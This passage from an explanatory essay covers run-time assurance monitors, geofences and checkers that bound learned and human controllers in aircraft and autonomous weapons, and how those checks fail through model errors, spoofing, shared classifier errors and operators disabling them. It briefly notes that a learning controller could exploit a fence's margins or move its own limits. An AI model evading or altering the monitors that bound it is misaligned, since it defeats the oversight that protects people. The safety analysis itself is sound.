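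For the vehicle and the wall, *h* = 2*d* − *v*². With the simple choice *α*(*h*) = *h*, the condition limits acceleration to at most *h*/(2*v*) − 1. The table compares the two designs when the vehicle is 50 metres from the wall and the driver requests full acceleration. Simplex again checks a tenth of a second ahead.

| Speed | Simplex output | Least-change output |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | +1.00 m/s² | +1.00 m/s² |
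| 9 m/s | +1.00 m/s² | +0.06 m/s² |
| 9.5 m/s | +1.00 m/s² | −0.49 m/s² |
| 9.95 m/s | −1.00 m/s² | −0.95 m/s² |

The least-change filter intervenes earlier and more gently than Simplex, which leaves the driver in control for longer and then brakes hard. A different *α* would change when the filter starts to intervene.

This works well for actions that lie on a scale, such as acceleration, because a filter can reduce them slightly. Releasing a weapon is closer to a yes-or-no choice. A filter can adjust the aim point or the approach, as the search inside Arkin's governor does, but it can only allow or block the release itself.

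### Checks in advance, checks on the fly

Engineers can work out the safe set before the machine runs, as with *v*² ≤ 2*d*, which makes the run-time check very quick. For anything as complicated as an aircraft, though, the calculation may be intractable. The methods that do work tend to produce a set much smaller than the true one, so the layer intervenes unnecessarily.

A look-ahead check avoids calculating the whole set. The monitor simulates the machine taking the requested action and then switching to the backup. It accepts the request if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a state already known to be safe, such as a car being parked or an aircraft circling clear of obstacles. However, the forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes.

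*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) extends look-ahead checking so that the backup controller doesn't need to be verified either. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are computers that control physical machines.) At each step, the backup proposes a sequence of commands that starts with the primary controller's request. The checker stores the sequence if it can show that the sequence keeps the system safe indefinitely. If a new proposal fails, or the calculation takes too long, the machine continues with the last stored sequence. Safety follows by induction, because the machine starts with a safe sequence and the checker only replaces it with another safe one. In a simulation where neural networks steered 15 F-16s across a circle at the same time, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart with the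 checker in place.

Mehmood and colleagues also point out that safety alone is trivial to achieve, because a checker could reject every new proposal. They therefore prove a second theorem giving conditions under which the primary controller never loses control. Its proposals must always leave a way back to safety, and the backup and the checker must detect that way back whenever it exists.

The layer also needs a rule for returning control to the primary controller. An unlatched design does this as soon as the danger condition ends. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as a set time passing or a human operator reviewing the problem.

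### The F-16 that pulled itself up

In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona blacked out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft was flying at more than 400 knots and went into a dive, falling from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the F-16 recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

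Auto GCAS is a Simplex design with a human as the primary controller. It continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and takes over if that path would come within a margin of the terrain on its stored map. The F-16 version has one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, which pilots know from training. Once started, the manoeuvre continues until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

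One might expect a collision avoidance system to put avoiding collisions first. Its designers put that third:

1. Do no harm. The system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, at too low a speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground.
2. Do not interfere. It must stay inactive during landings, and the pilot can turn it off.
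3. Prevent collisions.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order was critical to getting the system accepted. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would soon have switched off a system that kept taking over the controls. In a study of pilots' responses to the system, one said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

The designers therefore needed a measure of "too early". They defined the time available as zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less than 1.5 seconds available doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. In a dive like the student's, 1.5 seconds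 is roughly 1,350 feet of height.

Pilots can also choose between two modes. "Norm" has safety margins that suit most flying, while "min" reduces them for low-level work and protects less. These choices limit the mathematical guarantees, since theorems about a safe set don't apply when the pilot has switched the system off. But pilots trusted the system partly because they could switch it off.

Air Combat Command reports that the test programme, which ended in 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. In June 2023 the Air Force Research Laboratory credited the system with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft (Castrejon, 2023, *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*). The laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, presumably from an earlier count. On the same page, the laboratory estimates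 that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, a type of crash that accounts for three-quarters of F-16 fatalities. That estimate comes from one of the system's developers, but the saves are strong evidence that the system works.

The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in spring 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). The Navy is also adopting it for its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-warfare aircraft, as Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports.

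### A standard for software nobody can certify

Auto GCAS supervises a person, and much of the current interest in RTA comes from the hope that it can do the same for machine learning. Machine learning fits badly with the usual way aviation authorities approve software, which is to trace every piece of code to a requirement and show that the software contains nothing unintended. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that a neural network has nothing to trace in this way.

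In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published a way around this, the standard F3269. It covers unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions", which can include learned ones, and describes how monitors and backups can bound the aircraft's behaviour. Cofer says the goal is to get the Federal Aviation Administration to agree that such monitors are sufficient. Developers could then keep improving the complex function without having the aircraft recertified each time. The 2017 version follows the Simplex pattern, and a 2021 revision allowed for other kinds of filter.

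Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace demonstrated the approach on a taxiing aircraft. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position relative to the runway centreline from camera images. The team deliberately trained it badly, for example by using only morning images before an afternoon run. Separate monitors estimated the same position from GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and could slow or stop the aircraft. They intervened to keep it safe when the network's guidance was wrong.

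Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can when the task is staying on a runway, because GPS provides an independent check. But the obvious independent check for recognizing a hostile vehicle is another recognition system, which may be just as hard to verify.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The most public military tests of RTA around learned controllers use the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The Air Current describes its core protection as a set of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitor more than 200 limits. The Air Force left this system unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft in 2022 to run machine-learning models. Kerianne Hobbs, the lead author of the RTA tutorial, told Castrejon that engineers define a "sandbox"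 smaller than what the aircraft can physically do, and that a human pilot takes over if the learned controller leaves it.

Within those limits, the Air Force and the research agency DARPA tested learned controllers in dogfights against crewed F-16s. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Over 21 test flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Nobody could have fully re-verified a learned pilot at that pace, and in theory RTA removes the need to.

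Later campaigns covered more tasks. In the HAVE HEAT campaign, the X-62A flew 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, using a live infrared sensor to find its targets. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports that recent tests used outside companies' autonomy software and safety constraints. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes tests of software for evading missiles, again with test pilots on board who could disengage it.

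Least-change filtering has a close relative on the same aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe what they believe is the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Their system, Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with a backup command instead of solving an optimization problem:

*u′* = (1 − *λ*)*u* + *λu*_b.

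Here *u*_b is the backup's command, which was a level turn of up to 180 degrees in the geofence tests. The weight *λ* rises from near 0 deep inside the safe set to 1 at its edge.

Five flights in September 2024 covered 14 test points, and the pilots had instructions to try to break the limits. In one test the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll the aircraft into forbidden airspace, and Guardrails held it on a course parallel to the boundary. In another, Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, although it bobbed near the limits as control passed back and forth.

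The acceleration limit did slightly worse. The system capped the commanded load at 4 g, but the measured load exceeded this by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to their model, which treats the aircraft's response to commands as a simple lag when the real response is more complicated. They report a 100% success rate, which is fair for a flight test but not quite what "guarantee" normally means. They acknowledge that the assurance depends on the model.

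The framework can supervise an AI pilot, but in these flights the primary controller was human. A test pilot who deliberately tries to breach the limits is still a demanding test. The rule-bound view looks strong here because the filter acts on measured height and motion. If the sensors and the model are good enough, even a cleverer pilot can't take the aircraft below the minimum height.

These tests are weaker evidence for using run-time assurance on weapons. The sandbox protects the aircraft from crashing or breaking up, but an aircraft can stay inside it while attacking an unlawful target. Its fallback also requires a person in the cockpit, which an uncrewed combat aircraft doesn't have. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a swarm of fixed-wing drones could circle on non-intersecting paths until a human can intervene. This addresses only the flying, and it requires the drones to have fuel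 and a working link.

### What the guarantee rests on

The central theorem of RTA is that the system never breaks its limits, whatever commands the primary controller outputs, provided that the system starts inside the safe set and four further conditions are met.

The model of how the machine moves must be correct, or its errors must stay within known bounds. Suppose a wet road limits the vehicle in the braking example to 0.8 m/s² of deceleration. The monitor approves 10 m/s at 50 metres, the backup brakes as hard as it can, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. The proof is valid, but it assumes stronger braking than the wet road allows. Engineers can allow for this by proving safety against every disturbance up to a stated size. This shrinks the safe set, and the proof no longer applies if a disturbance exceeds that size.

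Sensing must be correct too. If the sensor reads 50 metres when the true distance is 45, the vehicle hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s, even with perfect brakes. Auto GCAS therefore includes integrity checks, and its designers preferred that it do nothing rather than act on a failed sensor.

The limit must be a condition on states that the machine can measure, such as staying above 18,700 feet. "Attack only combatants" can't serve directly as a limit because no instrument measures combatant status. A designer can instead require a recognition score of at least 0.90, as in the patrol drone, and prove that the drone never fires below that score. This proof doesn't show that the people in the picture are combatants.

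Finally, the fallback must itself be safe with respect to all the limits at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence. A modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first may pull up straight through the geofence. A single integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to build. Sometimes no such manoeuvre exists, so someone must decide beforehand which limit takes priority.

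### No pull-up for a missile

Pulling up works because it returns the aircraft to a state in which every normal option is open again, so a pilot who wakes can take the controls and fly home. No comparable recovery exists for a weapon that has already left the aircraft. Once an unguided bomb is falling, no command affects where it lands, so the safe set after release contains only the states from which the bomb will land acceptably without intervention.

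The monitor therefore has to do all its checking before release, and the checks have to cover the weapon's whole flight. Suppose the patrol drone drops a bomb that takes 30 seconds to reach the ground. In that time a person can walk 45 metres and a car at 15 m/s can travel 450 metres. The monitor needs a model of how civilians move as well as how the bomb falls, and the civilians are much harder to predict.

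Some weapons keep a fallback for longer. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it dives on a target, may be able to break off its dive. If it dives at 50 m/s and needs two seconds to pull out, it must start pulling out at least 100 metres from the target. Until that point, breaking off is a fallback, like braking before the wall, provided the munition has somewhere harmless to go. After that, like the vehicle doing 12 m/s, it has no fallback left.

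Before release, withholding fire can serve as the backup. In some ways it is better than pulling up, because it doesn't require predicting the aircraft's motion. Two of the patrol drone's limits, the distance from protected sites and the minimum confidence, restrict only its own fire, so the drone can't break either as long as it holds fire. The map boundary also restricts where the drone flies, so its fallback has to include circling inside the boundary while the fuel lasts, and then a way to land.

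This works only while the limits concern harm that the weapon itself might do. If a missile is five seconds from a ship and a civilian airliner is somewhere behind the missile, holding the ship's automatic gun's fire protects the airliner but may lose the ship. If the designers add the limit "no missile may reach the ship", in some states neither firing nor holding fire will be safe. The theorem doesn't establish which is preferable. The convoy drone has a milder form of this problem, since each refusal may lead to deaths on the road, even though losing trucks breaks none of its written limits.

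Safety systems also balance needless interventions against missed ones differently. Auto GCAS intervenes late because pilots hate false alarms. Lift doors reopen at the slightest obstruction because a needless delay does little harm, while closing on a hand can injure someone. The laws of war seem to call for a weapon whose checker intervenes as readily as lift doors reopen, but a commander under fire has a fighter pilot's reasons for disliking needless interventions. A commander who switches off the checker, however, mostly risks other people's lives, whereas a pilot who switches off Auto GCAS mostly risks their own.

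Even where holding fire is a good fallback, it does not protect against a mistaken approval. An aircraft filter that approves a slightly wrong command can usually correct the error a tenth of a second later, using fresh measurements, while the error is still small. Approval to release a bomb is final, so a single wrong reading at that moment is enough to cause a mistaken strike.

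## Geofences and limits of area and time

A machine can measure its own position and the time much more reliably than it can tell whether a truck is hostile. Limits on where and when a weapon may operate are therefore among the easiest to build into a checker.

A keep-in boundary encloses the area where a vehicle may operate, and a keep-out boundary surrounds a place it must not enter, such as an airport. Either can have a floor and a ceiling, so that it encloses a volume of air. Either can also start or stop applying at a set time. For a weapon, another boundary can mark the target area, the ground where its strikes may land.

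The patrol drone in the convoy example has one keep-in boundary, the strip extending 2 kilometres either side of the road. The circles around its protected sites are keep-out zones for its weapons, although the drone may fly over them. Its time limit is weaker because the order lasts "until the convoy has passed", and nobody can tell the drone that this has happened if the link is down. The drone could apply a fixed limit, such as 14:00, using only a clock.

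### Waypoints and fences

A waypoint list gives the autopilot a route to fly, but it can't restrain the aircraft if the autopilot fails. In August 2010 an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues use the incident to argue for a geofence that still works when the autopilot fails. Commercial geofences usually run on the autopilot's processor and use the same satellite receiver, so one fault can disable both the geofence and the autopilot.

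NASA's Langley Research Center built a prototype called Safeguard to remove this shared weakness. *SAFEGUARD*, by Dill, Young and Hayhurst, describes a device that has its own processor, power supply and positioning unit, and needs no data from the rest of the drone in flight. One output warns the autopilot, and the other goes to a separate mechanism that ends the flight, for example by cutting a battery cable. Both outputs start in a "violation" state and change only when the device has enough evidence that the drone is within its limits, so a drone whose fence has not started properly can't take off.

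Safeguard draws three lines around each region. The drone must never cross the hard boundary. The terminate boundary lies inside it, set back by the greatest distance the drone could travel after the device ends the flight. The warning boundary is set back further, by a multiple of that distance the operator chooses, so the autopilot has a chance to turn away first.

The central calculation determines whether a point lies inside a polygon, and it is simple enough for formal proof. The team proved many of the core functions correct, but the proofs apply to numbers of infinite precision, and computers round their numbers. The team therefore compared the code with the proven version on 500 polygons, with 200 test points each, and checked that any point on which the two disagreed lay very close to an edge.

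*SAFEGUARD*, a follow-up paper by Young, Dill and colleagues, reports flight tests in which an eight-rotor drone's flight plan ran straight into a keep-out zone over a road junction. The warning made the drone stop and back away. The autopilot then tried the same plan again, and the drone "bounced" off the zone twice more. It was slower on the later attempts, which shrank the buffer, so it got closer to the zone than the first time. In another test, the researchers simulated an autopilot failure, and the device forced a landing before the drone reached the zone.

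The fence worked in both tests, but the autopilot kept repeating the same plan despite the warnings. A controller that learned from each attempt could have discovered that flying slowly gets it closer to the line.

### How wide the margin has to be

The buffer is the gap between the constraint set and the safe set. Suppose a fixed-wing drone flies at 50 m/s directly towards a straight boundary, and its fallback is to turn away with its wings banked at 45 degrees. The radius of a level turn is

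*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *φ*),

where *v* is the speed, *φ* the bank angle and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The tangent of 45 degrees is 1, so *r* is 2,500/9.81, or about 255 metres. The aircraft gets closer to the boundary by one full radius before it is flying parallel to it. Half a second of delay before the turn begins adds 25 metres. If the position estimate may be wrong by 20 metres, the buffer comes to 300 metres.

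Speed matters most, because the turn radius grows with its square. At 25 m/s the same calculation gives about 96 metres. The quarter turn at 50 m/s takes eight seconds, during which a 10 m/s wind towards the boundary would carry the aircraft another 80 metres. The Safeguard prototype did not yet account for wind properly. Young and colleagues suggest assuming worse wind than forecast, or keeping the drone on the ground when the wind is too strong.

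Safeguard can't rely on the drone turning away from the boundary, because the autopilot that would steer it may have failed. Its buffer therefore depends on how far the drone travels after its motors stop. Ignoring air resistance and lift, an object moving horizontally at 50 m/s takes about five seconds to fall from 120 metres and travels roughly 250 metres forward. A sailplane or flying wing could glide much further, so Dill and colleagues would also force its control surfaces into positions that bring it down quickly.

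These margins set a minimum useful size for a fence. With a 300-metre buffer on each side, the patrol drone can use 3.4 kilometres of its 4-kilometre-wide strip. A keep-in box less than 600 metres wide would leave the drone nowhere to fly.

### Losing satellite navigation

Forces in a war jam satellite navigation routinely. A drone can continue for a while on inertial sensors, which track its movements from its last known position, but the error grows. If it grows by 1 metre per second (an invented figure, though a convenient one), the buffer after two minutes looks like this:

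| Part of the buffer | Satellite navigation working | Two minutes after losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 255 m | 255 m |
| Delay | 25 m | 25 m |
| Position error | 20 m | 140 m |
| Total | 300 m | 420 m |

The buffers narrow the usable part of the patrol drone's strip from both sides and meet in the middle after about 28 minutes. No position is then certain to be safe, even if the drone is still directly above the road.

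Spoofing is worse than jamming because an enemy who transmits false satellite signals can shift the calculated position without increasing the error that the receiver reports. The buffer then stays at 300 metres while the aircraft may be kilometres from its calculated position. A second, independent source of position would expose the mismatch. In its tests, NASA used a network of ground transmitters, which an army can't easily install in enemy territory.

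The usual fallbacks are also less reliable when the position is uncertain. To return to base, a drone must know where it is relative to the base. A drone that circles without correcting for a 10 m/s wind drifts 600 metres every minute. Landing or cutting the motors is consistent with NASA's premise that losing an unmanned aircraft isn't in itself a catastrophe, but an armed drone would leave explosives wherever it came down, possibly beside a village.

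Disarming is the fallback that needs no navigation. A designer could borrow Safeguard's start-up rule and keep the weapon disarmed except while the checker has good evidence that the drone is inside its permitted area and time. A disarmed drone still has to come down somewhere, but it can't attack anything on the way.

### Where the aircraft flies and where the weapon lands

A geofence around an aircraft does not automatically contain its weapons. If a drone flying level at 50 m/s releases an unguided bomb from 1,000 metres, the bomb falls for about 14 seconds and travels some 700 metres forward. If the drone is 500 metres inside its boundary and heading straight towards it at release, the bomb lands about 200 metres outside, even if the drone never crosses the boundary. A homing missile can also leave the fenced area by following a car across the boundary.

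The checker for a weapon therefore has to test the predicted point of impact, with margins for the error in that prediction and for the radius within which the explosion does harm. The patrol drone's rule requires impacts to be at least 300 metres from the clinic. Arkin's team gave the GBU-12 bomb an invented noncombatant radius of 2,000 feet (about 610 metres), and with that radius a bomb could land where the rule allows and still harm patients. Civilian geofencing has a mild version of this problem, and NASA's criteria for a reliable fence cover fast-moving debris that lands outside it.

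Limiting a weapon's effects with a geofence is simpler for a loitering munition because it explodes where it arrives. A boundary on its dive is therefore nearly a boundary on its effects, though it still needs a margin for the blast radius.

### Limits on weapons already in use

Weapons that don't move have the tightest area limits. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that many autonomous weapons now in use are fixed in place and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. They generally target objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships. Most operate only where there are no civilians, or where barriers keep civilians out.

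Some loitering munitions also meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The standard example is Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area its operators chose and dives on radar signals it detects there. Such an area, often called a search box, limits where the munition may look for a target. The search box, a target type and an expiry time together form a fixed rule.

Terminal autonomy, which Ukrainian drone units use against jamming, leaves less to software. A pilot chooses a target on the screen, and software steers the drone over the last stretch if the link fails. At 25 m/s the last 500 metres take 20 seconds, so there is little time for circumstances to change. The ICRC doesn't count locking on to a pre-defined target as enough to make a weapon autonomous. The pilot's choice largely replaces a search box as the limit on what the drone can strike. If the lock slips from an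 armoured vehicle to an ambulance beside it, however, a map boundary won't prevent the strike, because both vehicles are on the same side of it.

Drones that choose their own targets still seem uncommon. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (November 2026) cites activists who say forces have used them in select instances but not widely. The swarm near Bakhmut would be one instance.

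### Every possible strike in the box

The ICRC bases its case for limits on area and time on what a commander knows at launch. In the final version of its position paper, the ICRC (2026) argues that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, because that is the last chance for a person to judge whether the attack is lawful. It acknowledges that others define an attack differently. The commander doesn't know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where, and so must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make within its area while it is active would be lawful.

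Nobody can foresee what an autonomous weapon will strike across a whole province over a month, because a larger area contains more objects that might trigger a strike and a longer period gives the situation more time to change. The ICRC wants these weapons limited in area, duration and number of strikes, and used only where no civilians are present. It also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, since a soldier can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or being wounded.

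Among objects, the ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and may stop being lawful targets at any moment, as when a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning carries schoolchildren in the afternoon. The pickup truck with the heavy gun probably belongs in this second group, because the ICRC cites converted utility trucks as targets that a machine could confuse with the vehicles of fleeing civilians. Under the ICRC's proposal, the patrol drone could not attack the truck even far from the clinic. Commanders will object, with some justification, that an enemy could then protect its guns from these weapons by mounting them on pickups.

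The ICRC says that a weapon its user can't monitor and switch off should have a self-destruct or self-neutralization mechanism and a backup that deactivates the weapon. In its view, fitting these does not by itself satisfy the legal duty to take all feasible precautions. If another weapon would let a person stop the attack in time, the law may require the commander to use that one.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, contains similar limits. It lists target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements among the things states should restrict. It also includes a "defined perimeter" and a requirement that the system must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. This requirement is important for a learning controller, because a geofence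 does not reliably constrain a controller that can move it.

By the following summer, the draft had lost its restriction to military objectives by nature. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objects to this and asks states to restore the restriction. In November, according to ABC News, the states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, so none of these proposals is binding yet. The American directive separately requires limits on time and area.

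### A no-fly zone becomes a warning

Geofences can also weaken without any technical failure. The Chinese manufacturer DJI introduced one for its consumer drones in 2013. The drones compared their satellite position with a map of no-fly zones and would not enter a restricted area (Fortune, 2015).

In January 2025, according to a company statement (DJI, 2025), DJI replaced its previous maps of the United States with official data from the Federal Aviation Administration and turned its no-fly zones there into "Enhanced Warning Zones". A pilot who approaches one now gets an alert in the app and decides whether to continue. DJI had begun making the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier.

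DJI gave sensible reasons. Drone rules were sparse when it introduced the fence, but regulators have since mapped restricted areas themselves and required drones to broadcast their identity, which makes offenders easier to find. They also hold the operator responsible for the flight. Newsshooter quotes DJI as saying that the system "has always been an educational – not an enforcement – tool", but that is hard to reconcile with the fact that it stopped drones at the boundary.

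The drone can still detect that it is near a restricted area, but it now displays a message instead of blocking the flight. The owner installed this change by tapping "Update" in an app. A proof that the software detects every boundary crossing would have remained valid after the update.

### Whom, how many and why

Limits on area and time leave most of a targeting decision open, even if nobody relaxes them. With the right margins, they confine the weapon's effects to the chosen place and period, but they do not distinguish a tank from an ambulance there.

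A smaller area or a shorter period reduces the number of opportunities for a mistake. Suppose 50 civilian vehicles an hour use the convoy road, and the recognition software wrongly scores one in 1,000 of them above the threshold. A two-hour patrol would encounter 100 vehicles and produce an average of 0.1 false matches, while a 24-hour patrol would encounter 1,200 and produce 1.2. The shorter limit cuts the expected errors by a factor of 12 without any improvement to the software. This assumes that errors occur at random, which may not be true if the controller searches for views that produce high scores.

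The number of strikes needs its own limit, because otherwise a drone may use every weapon it carries before its time runs out. A strike counter is even easier to verify than a geofence, but it doesn't check whether a permitted strike is the right one.

The reason for a strike is harder to encode than limits of area and time. An expiry time is a proxy for the commander's purpose, and an attack can meet the time limit without serving that purpose. If a drone has authority to attack until 14:00 to protect a convoy, and the convoy gets through at 13:40, an attack at 13:50 breaks no limit of area or time. It may still achieve nothing, because the trucks have gone.

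States have tried such limits for more than a century on mines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. In 1996 states agreed on rules for landmines that included physical fences, monitoring and limits on how long the mines could remain active. A year later, a large majority of states decided that these rules were not enough for mines set off by a person and banned those mines outright, but the ban did not cover anti-vehicle mines.

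## Which limits a machine can check

A checker can enforce a geofence by comparing the weapon's measured position with a stored boundary. Limits on what the weapon may hit and how much harm it may do require information that is harder to get, so the checker's approval is less reliable for those limits.

### From altitude to excessive harm

One can sort limits into four kinds by what the checker has to know.

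| Kind of limit | Example | What the checker needs | What its approval is worth at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity | Stay below 1,000 metres | A measurement with a known error | The machine is within the limit, give or take that error |
| Look-up | No impact within 300 metres of a listed clinic | A position and a complete, current list | Nothing on the list is too close |
| Classification | Fire only at armed military vehicles | A judgment about what an object is | The software seldom errs on objects like those in its tests |
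| Evaluative standard | No civilian harm excessive for the advantage gained | A weighing of two unlike things | The attack agrees with a judgment that someone made earlier |

Physical limits support the strongest guarantees largely because their errors can be measured and allowed for. If a position may be wrong by 20 metres, the designer adds 20 metres to the buffer. No such margin can correct a list that omits a clinic or software that mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier. Physical quantities can also often be measured by several instruments that work in different ways, so comparing their readings can reveal a fault in one of them.

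This order usually holds, but a good classifier can be more reliable than a jammed satellite receiver. The philosopher Robert Sparrow favours a ban on autonomous weapons, but accepts in *Robots and respect* (2016) that existing systems can reliably tell military from civilian objects in some settings. These include anti-submarine warfare, air-to-air combat and attacks on air defences, where there are few civilian objects or the military ones have distinctive signatures.

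### A school in an old database

A look-up can fail even when the software works correctly. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 100 children. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) relays the fullest account of the cause, which comes from American media reports of an internal Pentagon investigation.

According to the officials quoted there, American intelligence had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Analysts noticed the change by 2019, but they recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

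The software's role is in dispute. The investigators reportedly found that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform. Some of them had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it.

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported pressure from Congress to release the findings. Days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said leaders had held off on ordering a standard intelligence review.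 As of September, the Pentagon had not released its findings and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, so the account of the cause relies on what officials told reporters.

There is no indication that an ethical governor or any other constraint layer was in use at Minab. The reports describe people who relied on an intelligence platform. A checker that correctly compared the site with its entry in the main database would still have approved the strike, because the database listed it as a military facility. A protected-site list would have stopped the attack only if someone had copied the analysts' correction into it.

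A designer can reduce this risk by also limiting how old a record can be. For example, a checker could block any attack on a fixed site unless someone has confirmed the site's use in the past 90 days. Comparing dates is about as easy for a machine as comparing altitudes. The rule would fail, though, if busy staff renewed the dates without looking at new images.

### Ten targets among a thousand objects

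When a weapon's software classifies objects as targets, the share it gets wrong depends heavily on how rare lawful targets are. Suppose a weapon examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are lawful targets, and its software detects 95% of lawful targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else. On average, it correctly identifies 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 lawful targets and mistakes 0.01 × 990 = 9.9 other objects for targets, so slightly more than half of its identifications are wrong.

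In general, if *p* is the proportion of objects that are lawful targets, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of identifications that are correct is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The same software gives very different results in different places:

| Lawful targets per 1,000 objects | Correct identifications | False identifications | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
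| 100 | 95 | 9 | 91% |
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 99% |

A commander therefore can't tell from the software's test scores alone how often it will pick the wrong object. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* makes a related complaint that critics of these weapons tend to treat reliability as a simple measure. The table supports that complaint, which applies equally to a manufacturer who advertises a single accuracy figure.

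An average can also hide a dangerous exception. Charles Trumbull's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025) describes an imaginary loitering weapon that identifies armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. In an area with 2 armoured vehicles and 40 school buses, it would on average pick out about 2 armoured vehicles and 4 school buses.

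Trumbull proposes using the weapon only at night, when the buses are empty, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are usually parked. This is sensible because a machine can check time and position much more easily than whether an object is a bus. But keeping the weapon away from schools requires an accurate list of them, which American forces reportedly lacked for Minab.

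### Two checkers, one camera

Adding a second classifier and firing only if both agree can reduce false alarms. If each has a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, both misidentify a given harmless object 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01%. Among the 990 harmless objects, the expected number of false identifications falls from 9.9 to about 0.1. The weapon also misses a few more real targets, since both classifiers must detect them, and finds about 9 of the 10 on average instead of 9.5. About 99% of its identifications are then correct.

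If both classifiers use the same camera or the same model, the second may repeat every mistake of the first. If it does, the combined false-alarm rate is still 1%, and the weapon still picks out 9.9 wrong objects. Most real pairs fall between this case and full independence. Let *c* be the chance that the second classifier wrongly flags an object that the first has wrongly flagged. The combined false-alarm rate is then *f* × *c*. With *c* at 30%, it is 0.3%, which is lower than the rate for one classifier but 30 times the rate for two independent ones.

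Measuring *c* takes a lot of testing. At a 1% false-alarm rate, 10,000 harmless objects produce only about 100 errors by the first classifier, and an independent second classifier would share about one of them. Different hardware doesn't guarantee independent errors, because two models trained on the same pictures may both mistake a crane for a gun. An enemy can also deliberately cause shared errors, for instance by putting a heater inside a dummy tank to fool both a camera and a heat sensor.

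A checker that is separate from the controller can still share its errors. Arkin's governor compares a certainty score with a threshold, but the robot's own perception software produces that score, so the governor does not independently check what the target is.

### What it takes to follow a law

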